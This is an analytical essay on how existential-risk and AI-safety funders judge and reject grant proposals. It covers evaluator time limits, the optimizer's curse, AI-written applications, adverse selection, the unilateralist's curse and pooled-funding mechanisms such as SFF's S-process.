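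Another of Alexander's reasons was a guess about what other funders had decided. A reviewer might assume that an able applicant had also applied to a better-suited programme, and would need ACX Grants only if that programme had refused. The reviewer would then treat the presumed refusal as a reason for ACX Grants to refuse too. Alexander wasn't sure this was right, but he took the argument seriously, and it decided some marginal cases.

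The 2025 round was almost the same size, with 654 applications and 42 grants. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says many of the other 612 applicants had great ideas. Alexander rejected some proposals because he could not investigate them deeply enough to feel comfortable, and others because of conflicts of interest, a shortage of money or a poor fit with the programme's approach. Conflicts of interest did not always rule out a grant. One 2025 grant went to a company that makes germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, although its co-founder is a friend of Alexander's and a long-standing evaluator for the programme. An outside funder helped pay for that grant.

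These statements are good evidence that funders sometimes reject proposals for reasons other than quality, but weak evidence of how often they do. Alexander gives no count for any of the reasons, and he had reason to be kind because he was writing to 612 disappointed people. ACX Grants also covers an unusually wide range of subjects. Its 2025 grants included asteroid-hunting software, genetically engineered corn and the treatment of shrimp, and few evaluators could judge all of these. A fund that supports only AI safety should receive fewer proposals that its evaluators can't judge.

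grantmaking.ai did publish numbers, and they support the critic better than the overall rate does. Its reviewers endorsed 91 applications, and the programme funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed applications got nothing from the round. At the average size of the grants it made, funding another 58 would have cost about $1.8 million. Another 347 applications were neither screened out nor endorsed. Reviewers may have read these closely and declined to support them, or may have had no time to form a view.

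How much the 58 matter depends on how strongly an endorsement indicated quality. The three named reviewers had different tastes, and one of them, Gavin Leech of the research consultancy Arb, asked for critiques, evaluations of AI systems and "weird maybe-cool ideas". If one reviewer's approval was enough, some of the 91 may have been interesting but risky projects that the others would have refused. A reply to a would-be applicant under the announcement suggested that there was more money available than great applicants to fund. That fits the results only if many of the endorsed projects were less than great or their teams could find the money elsewhere.

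Some of them may have done so, since Lightcone Commons imports the programme's applications and expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Grantmaking.ai's organisers published a retrospective on 14 August and said their plans would take time to settle. By November they had not announced a second round.

In September 2026, the head of the company that runs SFF's grant process admitted that it had not put through some applications its evaluators had recommended, in remarks quoted by Manifund. The company has said that it does not want to recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI, or to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. It also asked a panel of outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants where people disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the harms. If an application was stopped at this stage, its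 rejection is weak evidence of what the evaluators thought of it.

Lack of time causes less visible losses. Zvi worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. Bergal says that Long-Term Future Fund managers mostly worked three to ten hours a week, with one manager evaluating most applications and the chair giving them a second look. When Bergal checked less experienced evaluators' work, they sometimes wanted to reject a grant that Bergal thought would be really good. They also sometimes missed a reason a grant would be bad, so more careful evaluation would not have led only to more acceptances.

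A former manager of the same fund was more critical in a comment under Bergal's post. The commenter wrote that managers short of time relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant, so people they already knew had a much better chance. Managers were more likely to miss promising candidates from outside the effective altruism and rationalist communities. They were also more likely to miss ambitious new organisations, because a large budget or an unfamiliar theory of change takes longer to assess. If this is right, the fund's mistakes were concentrated among outsiders and new ideas, and the error rate for those groups could be high even if the overall rate was low.

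Some applicants who appear among the unsuccessful had received no decision. In a comment on *Long-Term Future Fund: April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one wrote that they had applied four months earlier and had received no reply to two emails. The fund apologised. Its median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but Bergal put the mean over the fund's whole history at 54 days, a figure raised by a few very slow applications. Applicants who don't hear back by the date they need an answer have effectively been turned down, even though nobody judged their proposals.

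### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Funders could resolve much of the uncertainty about what a rejection rate shows by recording why they reject each proposal when they reject it. A useful record would at least distinguish projects that were below the bar, projects that might do harm, projects above the bar that the funder couldn't afford, and projects that nobody had the time or knowledge to judge. The Long-Term Future Fund could already do part of this by using its scores to identify applications that failed only because the threshold had risen.

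Without such records, it is hard to know how many refusals result from too little money or from too few people to vet proposals. Which shortage is the larger problem is a separate dispute.

Stated reasons for rejection can be unreliable, because a busy evaluator can call a project weak when they did not understand it. What happens to rejected applicants later offers an outside check. If another funder supports a rejected project and it does well, the first evaluator probably underrated it, although the rejection may have delayed it by only a few months. If nobody else funds the project, the team usually gives up and there is no result to observe. This check can therefore identify some mistakes but not the good projects that never began, which matter most in judging what a high rejection rate shows.

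Tracing those histories would require following projects from one funder to the next, and public grant lists are incomplete. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the money that the Long-Term Future Fund recommended went to grants it did not report publicly. Lightcone Commons is better placed than most funders to follow projects this way, since it already gathers applications from three other sources.

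The most direct test would be to give a random sample of rejected applications to new reviewers who do not know the first decision. In the 600-project example, a sample of 50 from the 511 rejected would contain one or two good ones. If the new reviewers made errors at the same rates as the original screening, they would pass about six of the 50, five of them wrongly. If 10% of the rejected projects were good, the reviewers would pass about eight. A sample of 50 is too small to tell these two cases apart.

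A larger sample would help, as would including projects whose quality is better known, such as old grants that clearly succeeded or failed. The funder could then estimate how often the new reviewers miss good work or pass weak work, and correct the count for those errors. Few grants in existential-risk work have a clear outcome, so even a well-designed review would leave a wide margin of error.

grantmaking.ai's round would suit such a test, because most of its applications are public. The new reviewers would have to work without the original comments. Someone warned under the announcement that reviewers might anchor on early comments or familiar names, and the organisers replied that they had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but had decided against it for that round. The 91 endorsements may therefore contain fewer than 91 independent opinions.

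AI could let funders reread a whole pool of applications cheaply. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a research funder that ran more than 200 past applications through an AI system. The system ranked them all in two days for roughly $200, against about $3,000 for the usual process, and did as well as generalist reviewers at picking out the proposals the funder had gone on to support. This test measures agreement with past decisions, so a system with a perfect score would repeat every mistake the funder had made. A funder would learn more from the rejected applications that the system ranks highly, and could send those to specialists along with a random sample of the rest.

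## Judging proposals whose value cannot be checked in advance

Sending rejected applications to new reviewers helps only if the reviewers can recognise a good project, and in existential-risk work that can be hard even after the project has ended. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on preventing the spread of its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his co-authors took the task force's report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who worked with Carter on a law to help secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the programme it created had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), offers it as an example of how much benefit technology governance can bring. Few grants have a clearer record, yet nobody knows whether any of those warheads would otherwise have reached terrorists.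 The foundations also had to decide whether to fund the work before they knew if any senator would listen.

### What makes the value hard to see

A theory of change with many steps magnifies small disagreements about each step. The policy fellowship in the earlier example depends on four steps, from attracting able applicants to making decisions safer. An evaluator who gives each step an 80% chance puts the chance of all four succeeding at 41%, while a colleague who gives each step 60% puts it at 13%. Both estimates for a single step are reasonable. Running the fellowship for a year would mostly provide evidence about the first step or two.

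Asking experts doesn't always narrow the range. Open Philanthropy funded two groups that studied whether language models make biological attacks easier. One found that the models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, at the think tank RAND, found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of an attack. Berger and Oehlsen note in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the two papers looked at somewhat different conditions. An evaluator judging a related proposal would still have had to decide which paper to rely on.

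In AI governance, experts may also disagree about whether success would be good, which Muehlhauser calls "sign uncertainty". Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser considers a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of having roughly no effect and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The expected benefit is 40 units, or one for every $25,000. If half of that 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit drops to 10 units, or one for every $100,000, even though the chance of producing 100 units of benefit is still 40%.

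Open Philanthropy responded by funding research into which goals would be good to pursue, along with scholarships, training and new institutions. It also supported people who disagreed with one another about the risks. Funding people postpones the choice of goals until they know more, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about which goals are good, since they will eventually pursue some goal.

A start-up investor can usually lose no more than the money invested, but a grant can also do harm. *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, draws this contrast, and the fund's managers try to screen out work that could speed up AI progress or make dangerous AI look safe. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted past grants, including some for advocacy that caused a political backlash and some for poor research that discredited a promising approach.

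Evaluators often do not know the applicant. Many people who apply for small grants are students or are changing careers, and have little work in the field to inspect. The evaluator then has to guess whether the plan would work and whether the applicant could carry it out.

### How uncertainty lowers a proposal's rating

Suppose the funding bar is 1 unit of good per dollar. From experience, an evaluator believes that the proposals in the pool are worth 0.5 on average, with a variance of 0.25. (Variance measures how spread out values are, and its square root is the standard deviation, here 0.5.) A new proposal looks as if it is worth 3. Projects that good are very rare in this pool, so the evaluator has probably overestimated it, and the best guess lies somewhere between 0.5 and 3. If the true values and the errors both follow a bell curve, the best guess is:

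adjusted estimate = m + [s² ÷ (s² + e²)] × (x − m)

Here m is the average value in the pool, s² is the variance of true values, x is the evaluator's first estimate, and e² is the variance of the error in that estimate. A less legible proposal has a larger e².

If e² is 1, the fraction in the formula is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. The proposal seemed to beat the average by 2.5 units, but the evaluator keeps only a fifth of that, so the estimate falls from 3 to 1.0, exactly at the bar. If better evidence reduces e² to 0.25, the fraction rises to a half and the estimate falls only to 1.75.

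| | Legible proposal (error variance 0.25) | Illegible proposal (error variance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the evaluator's estimate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Adjusted value of an estimate of 3 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| Estimate needed to reach the bar | 1.5 | 3 |
| Chance of funding if the project is truly worth 1.5 | 50% | 7% |
| Chance of funding if the project is truly worth 2 | 84% | 16% |

A project worth 2 does twice as much good per dollar as the bar requires, and only about one in 740 projects in this pool is as good. If such a project is illegible, even a careful funder will refuse it five times out of six. Accepting illegible proposals with estimates below 3 would bring in more projects like this one, but on average the extra grants would do less good per dollar than the bar requires.

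The formula corrects for a bias that *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes in business decisions. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if the estimates are right on average, because the highest one is probably too high. In the paper's example, three options are each worth zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook that puts the figure at about 2 for 30 options.

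A funder that applies a bar to unadjusted estimates has the same problem. If it funded every illegible proposal in the example with an estimate above 1, its grants would have an average estimate of 1.73 but an average true value of 0.75, so it would think they were well above its bar when on average they fell below it.

A commenter under Muehlhauser's post used an example to show how the optimizer's curse favours uncertain options. Ten boxes contain gold coins. The first has a reliable label that reads 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19 coins, and the highest reads 60. Someone who trusts the labels will take the box marked 60 and get 45 coins instead of 50. If all ten labels had been equally unreliable, the formula for correcting the curse would have lowered the high ones without changing their order. It changes the order only when some estimates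 deserve more trust than others, so differences in how easily projects can be assessed can decide which one gets funded.

The result depends on what the evaluator believes about the pool. Another commenter objected that it isn't obvious which prior belief to use. If true values had a variance of 1 instead of 0.25, the illegible proposal with an estimate of 3 would come out at 1.75, the same as the legible one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

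Many existential-risk funders believe that a few projects do most of the good. ARM Fund compares its approach to that of a venture capital firm that backs many start-ups and expects to profit from a few. On that view, outstanding projects are more common than the bell curve in the example implies, so evaluators should discount very high estimates less. But funders can rarely measure how much good their past grants did, so they can't easily test this belief, and an enthusiastic evaluator could use it to defend almost any estimate.

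Better information is worth paying for when it could change the decision. Suppose the illegible proposal with an adjusted value of 1.0 asks for $1 million. A further investigation with an error variance of 0.25 might show that the project is well above the bar, or that it is below and the funder can spend the money on something worth 1 instead. On average this adds about 0.12 units per dollar, so the funder could justify spending up to about $120,000 on the investigation. For a $10,000 grant, the limit would be about $1,200. For a $1 million proposal with an adjusted value of 0.5, it would be under $6,000, because the new evidence would rarely raise the estimate above the bar.

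### The signs evaluators use instead

When evaluators can't observe a project's value, they look for signs that tend to go with it. References are among the most useful, because former colleagues know whether someone finishes work and treats people decently. References help less when the applicant has worked alone or the evaluator doesn't know the referees. Applicants can also choose friendly referees, so a careful evaluator contacts people the applicant didn't list.

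A track record shows that someone can do a certain kind of work, and it is most informative when the new project resembles the old one. In this field it usually shows that a person published papers or ran courses, not that the work reduced any risk. An applicant can make it look stronger by claiming credit for a group's results. Newcomers have no track record, and ARM Fund accepts other signs of promise from them.

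Even a public rating may be weak evidence of ability. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off coding jobs. They estimated that what employers could see about a worker, such as their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

Prestige is a sign that a selective university or company has already vetted the applicant. Evaluators who rely on it will miss people who never had that chance, and those whose best work is not public. Muehlhauser argues in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks has come from dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes for years. His examples include AI companies' safety policies and export controls on chips. A team can also appear prestigious by listing famous advisers who will do very little.

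Shared connections are a quick source of candid information, since a mutual friend may say things that a referee would not put in writing. Relying on them favours people who already move in the evaluator's circles, as the former Long-Term Future Fund manager complained when describing how busy managers made decisions. An ambitious applicant can also make the right connections by going to the right events. Evaluators can mistake a rumour for a consensus if five people praise an applicant but four of them are repeating what the fifth told them.

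Clear writing suggests that an applicant has thought the plan through and put effort into the proposal. But judging proposals by their writing puts people working in a second language at a disadvantage, and applicants with money can hire someone to write for them.

Evaluators can judge a familiar kind of organisation, such as another research fellowship, more easily because they can compare it with earlier ones. Applicants can exploit this by presenting an unusual project as a fellowship or an institute. Projects in new formats are at a disadvantage. When Robert Miles wanted to make videos explaining AI safety, other funders were sceptical of technical communication outside academic papers and dense blog posts. The Long-Term Future Fund funded the videos, partly to learn whether the approach could work. They have since reached hundreds of thousands of new people, and ARM Fund counts the grant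 among its team's better ones.

These signs are correlated. A graduate of a famous university is more likely to have well-known referees, share friends with the evaluator and know what funders like to read. An evaluator who treats each sign as independent evidence will think the error variance has fallen a lot when it has barely fallen.

Some judgements also mix relevant evidence with prejudice. The 80,000 Hours guide reports that grantmakers often say somebody would not "come across well on Capitol Hill". That is a fair concern about someone whose job would be to persuade members of Congress, but it can also keep out people who don't look or sound like those already there.

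### How applicants respond

Applicants learn what funders look for and adjust what they write. *Grant applications and grand narratives* is a post by someone who had applied to SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightspeed Grants. The Long-Term Future Fund and Lightspeed asked what impact the project would have on the world and how, and SFF's question was stronger still. The applicant wanted to offer nutrition tests to vegans in the effective altruism community and thought this was a good project, but when asked about impact, they felt an urge to make things up and to claim far more impact, with far more certainty, than they believed.

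The applicant argues that such questions favour people who feel no duty to be truthful and deter underconfident people. Evaluators can't easily correct for this. If most applicants double their claims and the evaluator halves every claim in response, someone who honestly reports a value of 1.4 ends up at 0.7 and misses the bar. Adjusting the claims also can't help people who never apply because the question intimidates them.

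Applicants who know the evaluators also have an advantage in answering this question. The same applicant once wrote only that a project would improve how effective altruists reason, and got the money. They felt able to stop there because they had a good idea of how the judges thought, and because Lightspeed had promised to ask follow-up questions. An outsider with an equally good project would probably have struggled to know how much to explain.

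An honest forecast can also miss the main benefit. After the applicant published a post about iron deficiency, several senior people in the community got tested on their own initiative, and some changed their supplements. The applicant had not known that iron would be the main problem, and would have felt uncomfortable listing "motivating others" as a plan.

Another application was for a review of research on stimulants. In response to questions about expansion, the applicant added a protocol that people could use to test medication on themselves, then noticed that they did not want to develop it and removed it before submitting.

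The pressure can affect which projects people choose as well as how they describe them. Zvi, who judged proposals for SFF in 2021, was concerned that organisations would choose work because it was easy to explain to funders. To see why they might, suppose an organisation in the example above can propose either a legible project worth 1.5 or an illegible one worth 2. The legible project has a 50% chance of funding and the illegible one has a 16% chance, so an organisation that needs the money will propose the legible one. The funder never sees the better project, so it doesn't appear in any count of rejections.

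The post suggests that application forms ask what a project is meant to achieve separately from how that would reduce existential risk, and that funders let someone they respect answer the second question. It also suggests asking for outcomes at the 5th, 50th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles. An ambitious applicant could then describe the best case without pretending it was likely, and the funder could hold the applicant to a modest result. One commenter doubted that rewording would help much, because funders want impact and applicants will exaggerate it however the question is put, and had more faith in reviewers who look for careful estimates and can spot inflated ones.

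### Applications written with AI

In another exchange under the post, a commenter said they had used ChatGPT to write the text for a database website because they found mission-statement prose harder than building the site. The applicant replied that ChatGPT creates the appearance of understanding that may not exist, and wanted it kept as far from grantmaking as possible.

According to the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, an action can reveal ability if it takes effort and able people find that effort easier. Galdin and Silbert tested this by measuring how closely each application on Freelancer.com was tailored to the job. Before language models became common, tailoring an application one standard deviation more closely improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether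 the worker would complete the job. After the models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Grantmakers should lose less, because they can interview applicants and call referees, whereas the simulated employers relied more heavily on price, and abler workers tended to be more expensive. But the loss could still be serious where writing was the best evidence available. If a well-written application had reduced the error variance from 1 to 0.25, losing that evidence would lower the adjusted value of a proposal estimated at 3 from 1.75 to the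 bar.

AI may also make proposals more alike. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much AI went into proposals to two American agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Among funded projects, abstracts with high AI involvement ranked about five percentile points lower for distinctiveness at NSF, and four at NIH, than those with low involvement, meaning they were closer to work the agency had recently funded. Having a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021 hardly changed their distinctiveness scores, so the difference was probably in the ideas as well as the wording.

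Qian and colleagues also had confidential data on successful and unsuccessful proposals from two large universities. Proposals with high AI involvement were about four percentage points more likely to be funded at NIH, while at NSF there was no clear difference. The analysis compares proposals by the same researcher, so differences in ability between researchers can't explain the result. It can't show that AI caused the higher success rate, because researchers may use AI more on their safer ideas.

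Funders cannot rely on detecting AI text to restore the old signal. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted words and phrases that language models overuse in 221,425 funded abstracts from NSF, NIH and UK Research and Innovation. Their frequency rose by between 27% and 54% after ChatGPT's release. It has since fallen well below its peak at NSF and UK Research and Innovation, perhaps because newer models use fewer of those words or because writers have learned to avoid them. In July 2025, NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work, but word counts would be a poor way to enforce that rule.

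Detecting AI use in proposals would not identify the weak projects. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) points out that AI can reduce the disadvantage of researchers who write poorly or work in a second language. It also warns that reviewers may keep rewarding polish after it stops being evidence of competence. Applicants would then compete on how well they use AI, and someone who wrote their own plain proposal would lose out.

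The number of proposals adds to the difficulty. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) reports that proposals are flooding national and international research programmes, and that reviewers can hardly cope without AI support. *FundingClaw* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that drafts proposals to fit several funding agencies' templates, though its developers have not yet checked its quality scores against panels of human experts. Some funders also use AI. According to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), La Caixa uses language models to pick out applications that are unlikely to succeed, and people quickly check these before rejection.

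References, past work and personal connections will probably count for more with existential-risk funders, because a language model can't easily produce them. This would make it harder for outsiders to get funding, even though AI might have helped them write better applications. Funders could limit the damage by talking to more applicants and asking them to defend the weakest step in their plan. These conversations take time, and evaluators have less of it for each application as the number of applications grows.

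### The case for legibility

Legibility also has advantages. If a grantmaker funds a friend because they privately believe the friend is brilliant, nobody else can tell whether the decision reflects good judgement or favouritism. A grantmaker who has to set out a theory of change and give evidence that a colleague can examine will find it harder to fund a weak project for personal reasons. Applicants without connections also benefit, because they can at least learn from published criteria what to demonstrate.

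Donors also need a clear case they can check. Without one, a donor who doesn't know the field can only trust the adviser or refuse. 80,000 Hours advises grantmakers who deal with such donors to bring out what makes the work interesting without exaggerating its potential. Grantmakers therefore face some of the same pressure as applicants, since donors, like grantmakers, may prefer the better story.

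A team's ability to explain its project's impact can be evidence of the project's quality. A commenter under *Grant applications and grand narratives* noted that people who monitor wastewater for new pandemics have no trouble explaining how their work could matter to the whole world. If a team can't give such an explanation, its project may have little effect. The applicant who wrote the post partly agreed, and ranked projects with a sound understanding of the problem and a large goal first, those with a sound understanding and a modest goal second, and those with a mediocre understanding and a grand goal last. On this view, funders should ask for a theory of change but give more credit for accuracy than for ambition.

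Funders can also make their reasons for a grant clear to outsiders, even when the project itself is hard to understand. An evaluator who backs an obscure idea can record who vouched for it, how those people know the applicant, what the evaluator expects to see within a year and what would count against renewal. A donor who can't judge the research could still notice that every referee was a friend of the applicant. ARM Fund allows for such grants. It prefers projects with a clear theory of change but will fund a vaguer one if its managers think it is good enough. Even a thorough record would omit some of the evidence behind the decision, because many referees speak frankly only when they know their remarks will stay private.

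## Combining the judgements of several evaluators and funders

Because many referees speak frankly only in private, the next funder to receive a proposal may learn that an earlier one rejected it but not why. The next funder has reason to be cautious because of what economists call adverse selection: better-informed funders have already paid for many of the best projects, so the proposals still seeking money tend to be worse than average.

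### What another funder's refusal shows

In 2023 Linchuan Zhang published examples of adverse selection from longtermist grantmaking. Some involved problems that a careful newcomer could discover, such as work that lacked rigour or never appeared. Others involved plagiarism, a lack of integrity or harm to other people. A funder that knows about these problems often can't publish them, because the people who reported the harm may have asked for secrecy, the evidence may fall short of proof, and a public accusation could ruin an innocent person. When a donor finds a polished project with an unexplained gap in its budget, several funders may have dropped it for a reason they all know but haven't made public.

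Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 projects are good enough to fund, and that a funder who evaluates all of them refuses 30% of those 200 and 90% of the other 800. It refuses 60 good projects and 720 weak ones, so a refused project has about an 8% chance of being good, down from 20%. If the funder had time to read only half the proposals and refused the rest unread, it would refuse 130 good projects and 760 weak ones, and the chance would be about 15%. A second funder therefore needs to know whether the first one read the proposal before refusing it.

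A large funder's decision not to support a project is sometimes a reason for other donors to fund it. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a critique by one of that year's SFF evaluators, notes that Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of Coefficient's grants, leaves some good projects unfunded. In many cases, Good Ventures is happy for other AI safety donors to support those projects instead of the organisations it already funds in full.

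A funder can ask another why it refused a proposal, but people share damaging information mainly with those they trust, so new donors learn the least. Some funders don't ask, and assume that a better-suited funder must have had a good reason to refuse, as the ACX Grants reviewers did in marginal cases. This assumption would hurt applicants less if funders published the reasons that don't reflect badly on the applicant, such as the funder's failure to find an expert, though readers would then suspect the worst about any refusal left unexplained.

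### The unilateralist's curse

A funder that ignores every earlier refusal creates a different problem, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any one of several well-meaning people can start something alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, and that person has often made the largest mistake.

Suppose a project would do net harm, with a true value of −1 on a scale where 0 is neutral. Each funder's estimate has an error drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a funder approves the project if its estimate is above 0. A single funder approves it 16% of the time. If five funders judge it independently and any one of them can fund it alone, at least one approves it 58% of the time.

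The group's decision rule changes that figure a great deal. The table compares the harmful project with a good one worth +1.

| Decision rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five can approve | 58% | over 99% |
| At least three of five must approve | 3% | 97% |
| The average of five estimates must be above 0 | 1% | 99% |
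| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42% |

Giving every evaluator a veto stops almost all the harmful projects but also stops more than half of the good ones. Averaging does very well in this example because all five evaluators are equally well informed and their errors are unrelated. Real evaluators often share sources, and one of them may understand a proposal far better than the rest.

The curse matters most when a project could harm others, for example by publishing dangerous biological research or provoking a political backlash. If a weak project would only waste its grant, it is less worrying that any of five funders could approve it, and having five funders also helps good projects get funded when one funder has misjudged them.

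Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position talk to one another before acting, or discount their own estimate because their approval makes a difference only if everyone else has declined. The discount can be very large. If harmful and good projects like those in the table are equally common, a funder who likes a project that four others have refused should put the odds that it is harmful at about 150 to 1. This figure holds only if all four studied the project and reached their views independently.

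### Deference and waiting

If funders take that advice too readily, one funder's opinion can decide which projects the whole field funds. In the pool of 1,000 projects, a project that four funders have independently refused has a 0.3% chance of being good. If only the first funder judged it and the other three copied the decision, the chance is still about 8%. A fifth funder who mistakes the copies for separate judgements will underestimate the project's chances by a factor of 25.

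Five of the field's main funders turned down the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress on AI safety and shut down in 2025 for lack of money. These refusals may all have been right, but they reflect fewer than five independent judgements of the group's work. Open Philanthropy doubted its political skills, but also said that money for lobbying groups was especially scarce, partly because donors get less favourable tax treatment. Longview said it knew of more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. One SFF evaluator had mainly deferred to people in Washington. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, asked about the group later, did not know enough to hold a strong view.

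The same problem could spread as new donors arrive. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) predicts that many of them will give their money to cautious regranting organisations that worry about adverse selection, make correlated mistakes and miss small or odd projects. He is an evaluator for a system meant to compete with such organisations, but his prediction follows from the arithmetic if each organisation treats the others' refusals as evidence.

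Funders can also agree that a project is good and still not fund it. If two donors would each pay for it alone but prefer the other to pay, both may wait, and in the meantime the applicant can't hire anyone or sign a lease. A conditional pledge reduces the reward for waiting. Manifund reports that Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million for Lightcone Commons' first round if other funders matched it, so a donor who held back risked the round losing Tallinn's money as well.

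### One approver or a committee

Coefficient Giving moved to a single approver besides the main investigator so that the people who know most about a grant would have more say. If the two people judged independently and both had to approve, the harmful project in the table would pass 2.5% of the time and the good one 71%. But the approver relies largely on what the investigator has written, so the second opinion probably adds much less protection than an independent one would.

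This rule can help an unusual proposal, because the applicant has to find only one investigator who understands it and can explain it to one colleague. But if the proposal reaches the wrong investigator, nobody else may look at it closely. Coefficient has removed steps mainly for grants that are clearly above its bar, where another check would seldom change the decision, but the person who decides that a grant is clearly above the bar is often the one who likes it most.

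Committees that average scores are more likely to reject unusual proposals. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 threshold of 2.9, a proposal that three managers each scored at 3 would pass. A proposal that a specialist scored at 5 and two colleagues who didn't understand it scored at 1 would average 2.3 and fail. The colleagues' scores would count as evidence against the project even though they reflect a lack of knowledge.

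A committee can reduce this problem by letting its members rely on one another. *Long-Term Future Fund* (Toner, Wage and colleagues, 2019) describes a round of 23 grants, totalling $923,150, that the managers chose through independent votes and a discussion aimed at consensus. The manager most excited about each grant usually wrote the public explanation. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, partly because he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. He left it to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to assess the results.

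Oliver Habryka recommended a $30,000 grant to the doctoral student Alex Turner even though he thought Turner's line of research was very unlikely to solve the main problems. He admired how Turner taught himself the subject and published early ideas for criticism. But he recommended the grant because people whose judgement he trusted were excited about the research, and said he probably would not have done so otherwise. An evaluator who scored only his own view of the research might have caused the proposal to be rejected.

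The same round included $28,000 to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about scientific reasoning to participants in mathematics olympiads. Habryka did not know the applicant and had no strong endorsement of the team. He was reassured that the team was working with two groups that had run similar projects, and that little could go wrong. Limited potential for harm is a good reason to let one enthusiastic evaluator decide, because even if the unilateralist's curse led to a bad grant, little would be lost beyond the grant money.

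### The S-process

In the S-process (the "S" stands for simulation), several evaluators get separate budgets, and the funders set their sizes. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the inputs as a table of marginal utility functions, which are curves showing how much good each additional dollar would do.

First, every evaluator draws a curve for each application they want to support, showing how much each additional dollar would be worth. Suppose an evaluator thinks the first dollar to one project is worth 10 units, with the value falling steadily to 0 at $1 million. A second project starts at 6 and falls steadily to 0 at $1.2 million. If there is $1 million to give, the software sends the first $400,000 to the first project, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6. It then divides the rest so that the next dollar stays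 equally valuable at both. The first project ends up with $600,000 and the second with $400,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 4 units.

The evaluators then read one another's notes, argue and redraw their curves. Meanwhile, each funder draws similar curves showing how much they value sending more money through each evaluator. A funder might trust one evaluator's top few choices more than anyone else's, but still prefer a second evaluator's top choice to the first evaluator's tenth. The software uses both sets of curves to simulate many ways of dividing the money. Nobody knows an evaluator's final budget until the funders settle their curves. In the 2025 round, the funder could still adjust individual grants.

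SFF also adds an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of the other evaluators' curves. It tends to help projects that many evaluators like moderately. In 2025 it accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a safety research group.

Each evaluator in the S-process can support projects that the others dislike. SFF's 2025 evaluators worked in three groups, called tracks, and 30 of the 88 recommendations got all their money from a single track. This independence is the S-process's main advantage for unusual proposals, because a specialist with a budget can support a project that would fail on an average score. It also gives less protection against the unilateralist's curse, because an evaluator who thinks a project is harmful has to persuade its supporters or the funder.

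When two funders want the same project, Lightcone Commons splits the cost between them in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $6 million and another has $2 million, and both most want Project A, which needs $2 million. The first pays $1.5 million and the second pays $0.5 million, leaving them with $4.5 million and $1.5 million.

The smaller funder's next choice is Project B, which needs $1 million. The larger funder does not want B, so the smaller funder pays for it alone and has $0.5 million left. Its third choice is Project C, which it would fund up to $2 million and the larger funder would fund up to $3 million. They split the first $2 million three to one, which uses up the smaller funder's budget. The larger funder pays the last $1 million alone and has $2 million left for its own third choice, Project D.

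| | Larger funder | Smaller funder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | $1.5M | $0.5M | $2M |
| Project B | – | $1M | $1M |
| Project C | $2.5M | $0.5M | $3M |
| Project D | $2M | – | $2M |
| All projects | $6M | $2M | $8M |

If the two funders had acted without telling each other, each might have given Project A the full $2 million. A would then have received twice what it needed, B nothing and D only $1 million. Splitting the cost of A frees $2 million, which gives B and D another $1 million each.

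The proportional rule also matters to small donors. In Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 programme from the same team, evaluators who backed the same part of a grant split its cost equally. Splitting Project A equally would have taken half the smaller funder's money but only a sixth of the larger funder's.

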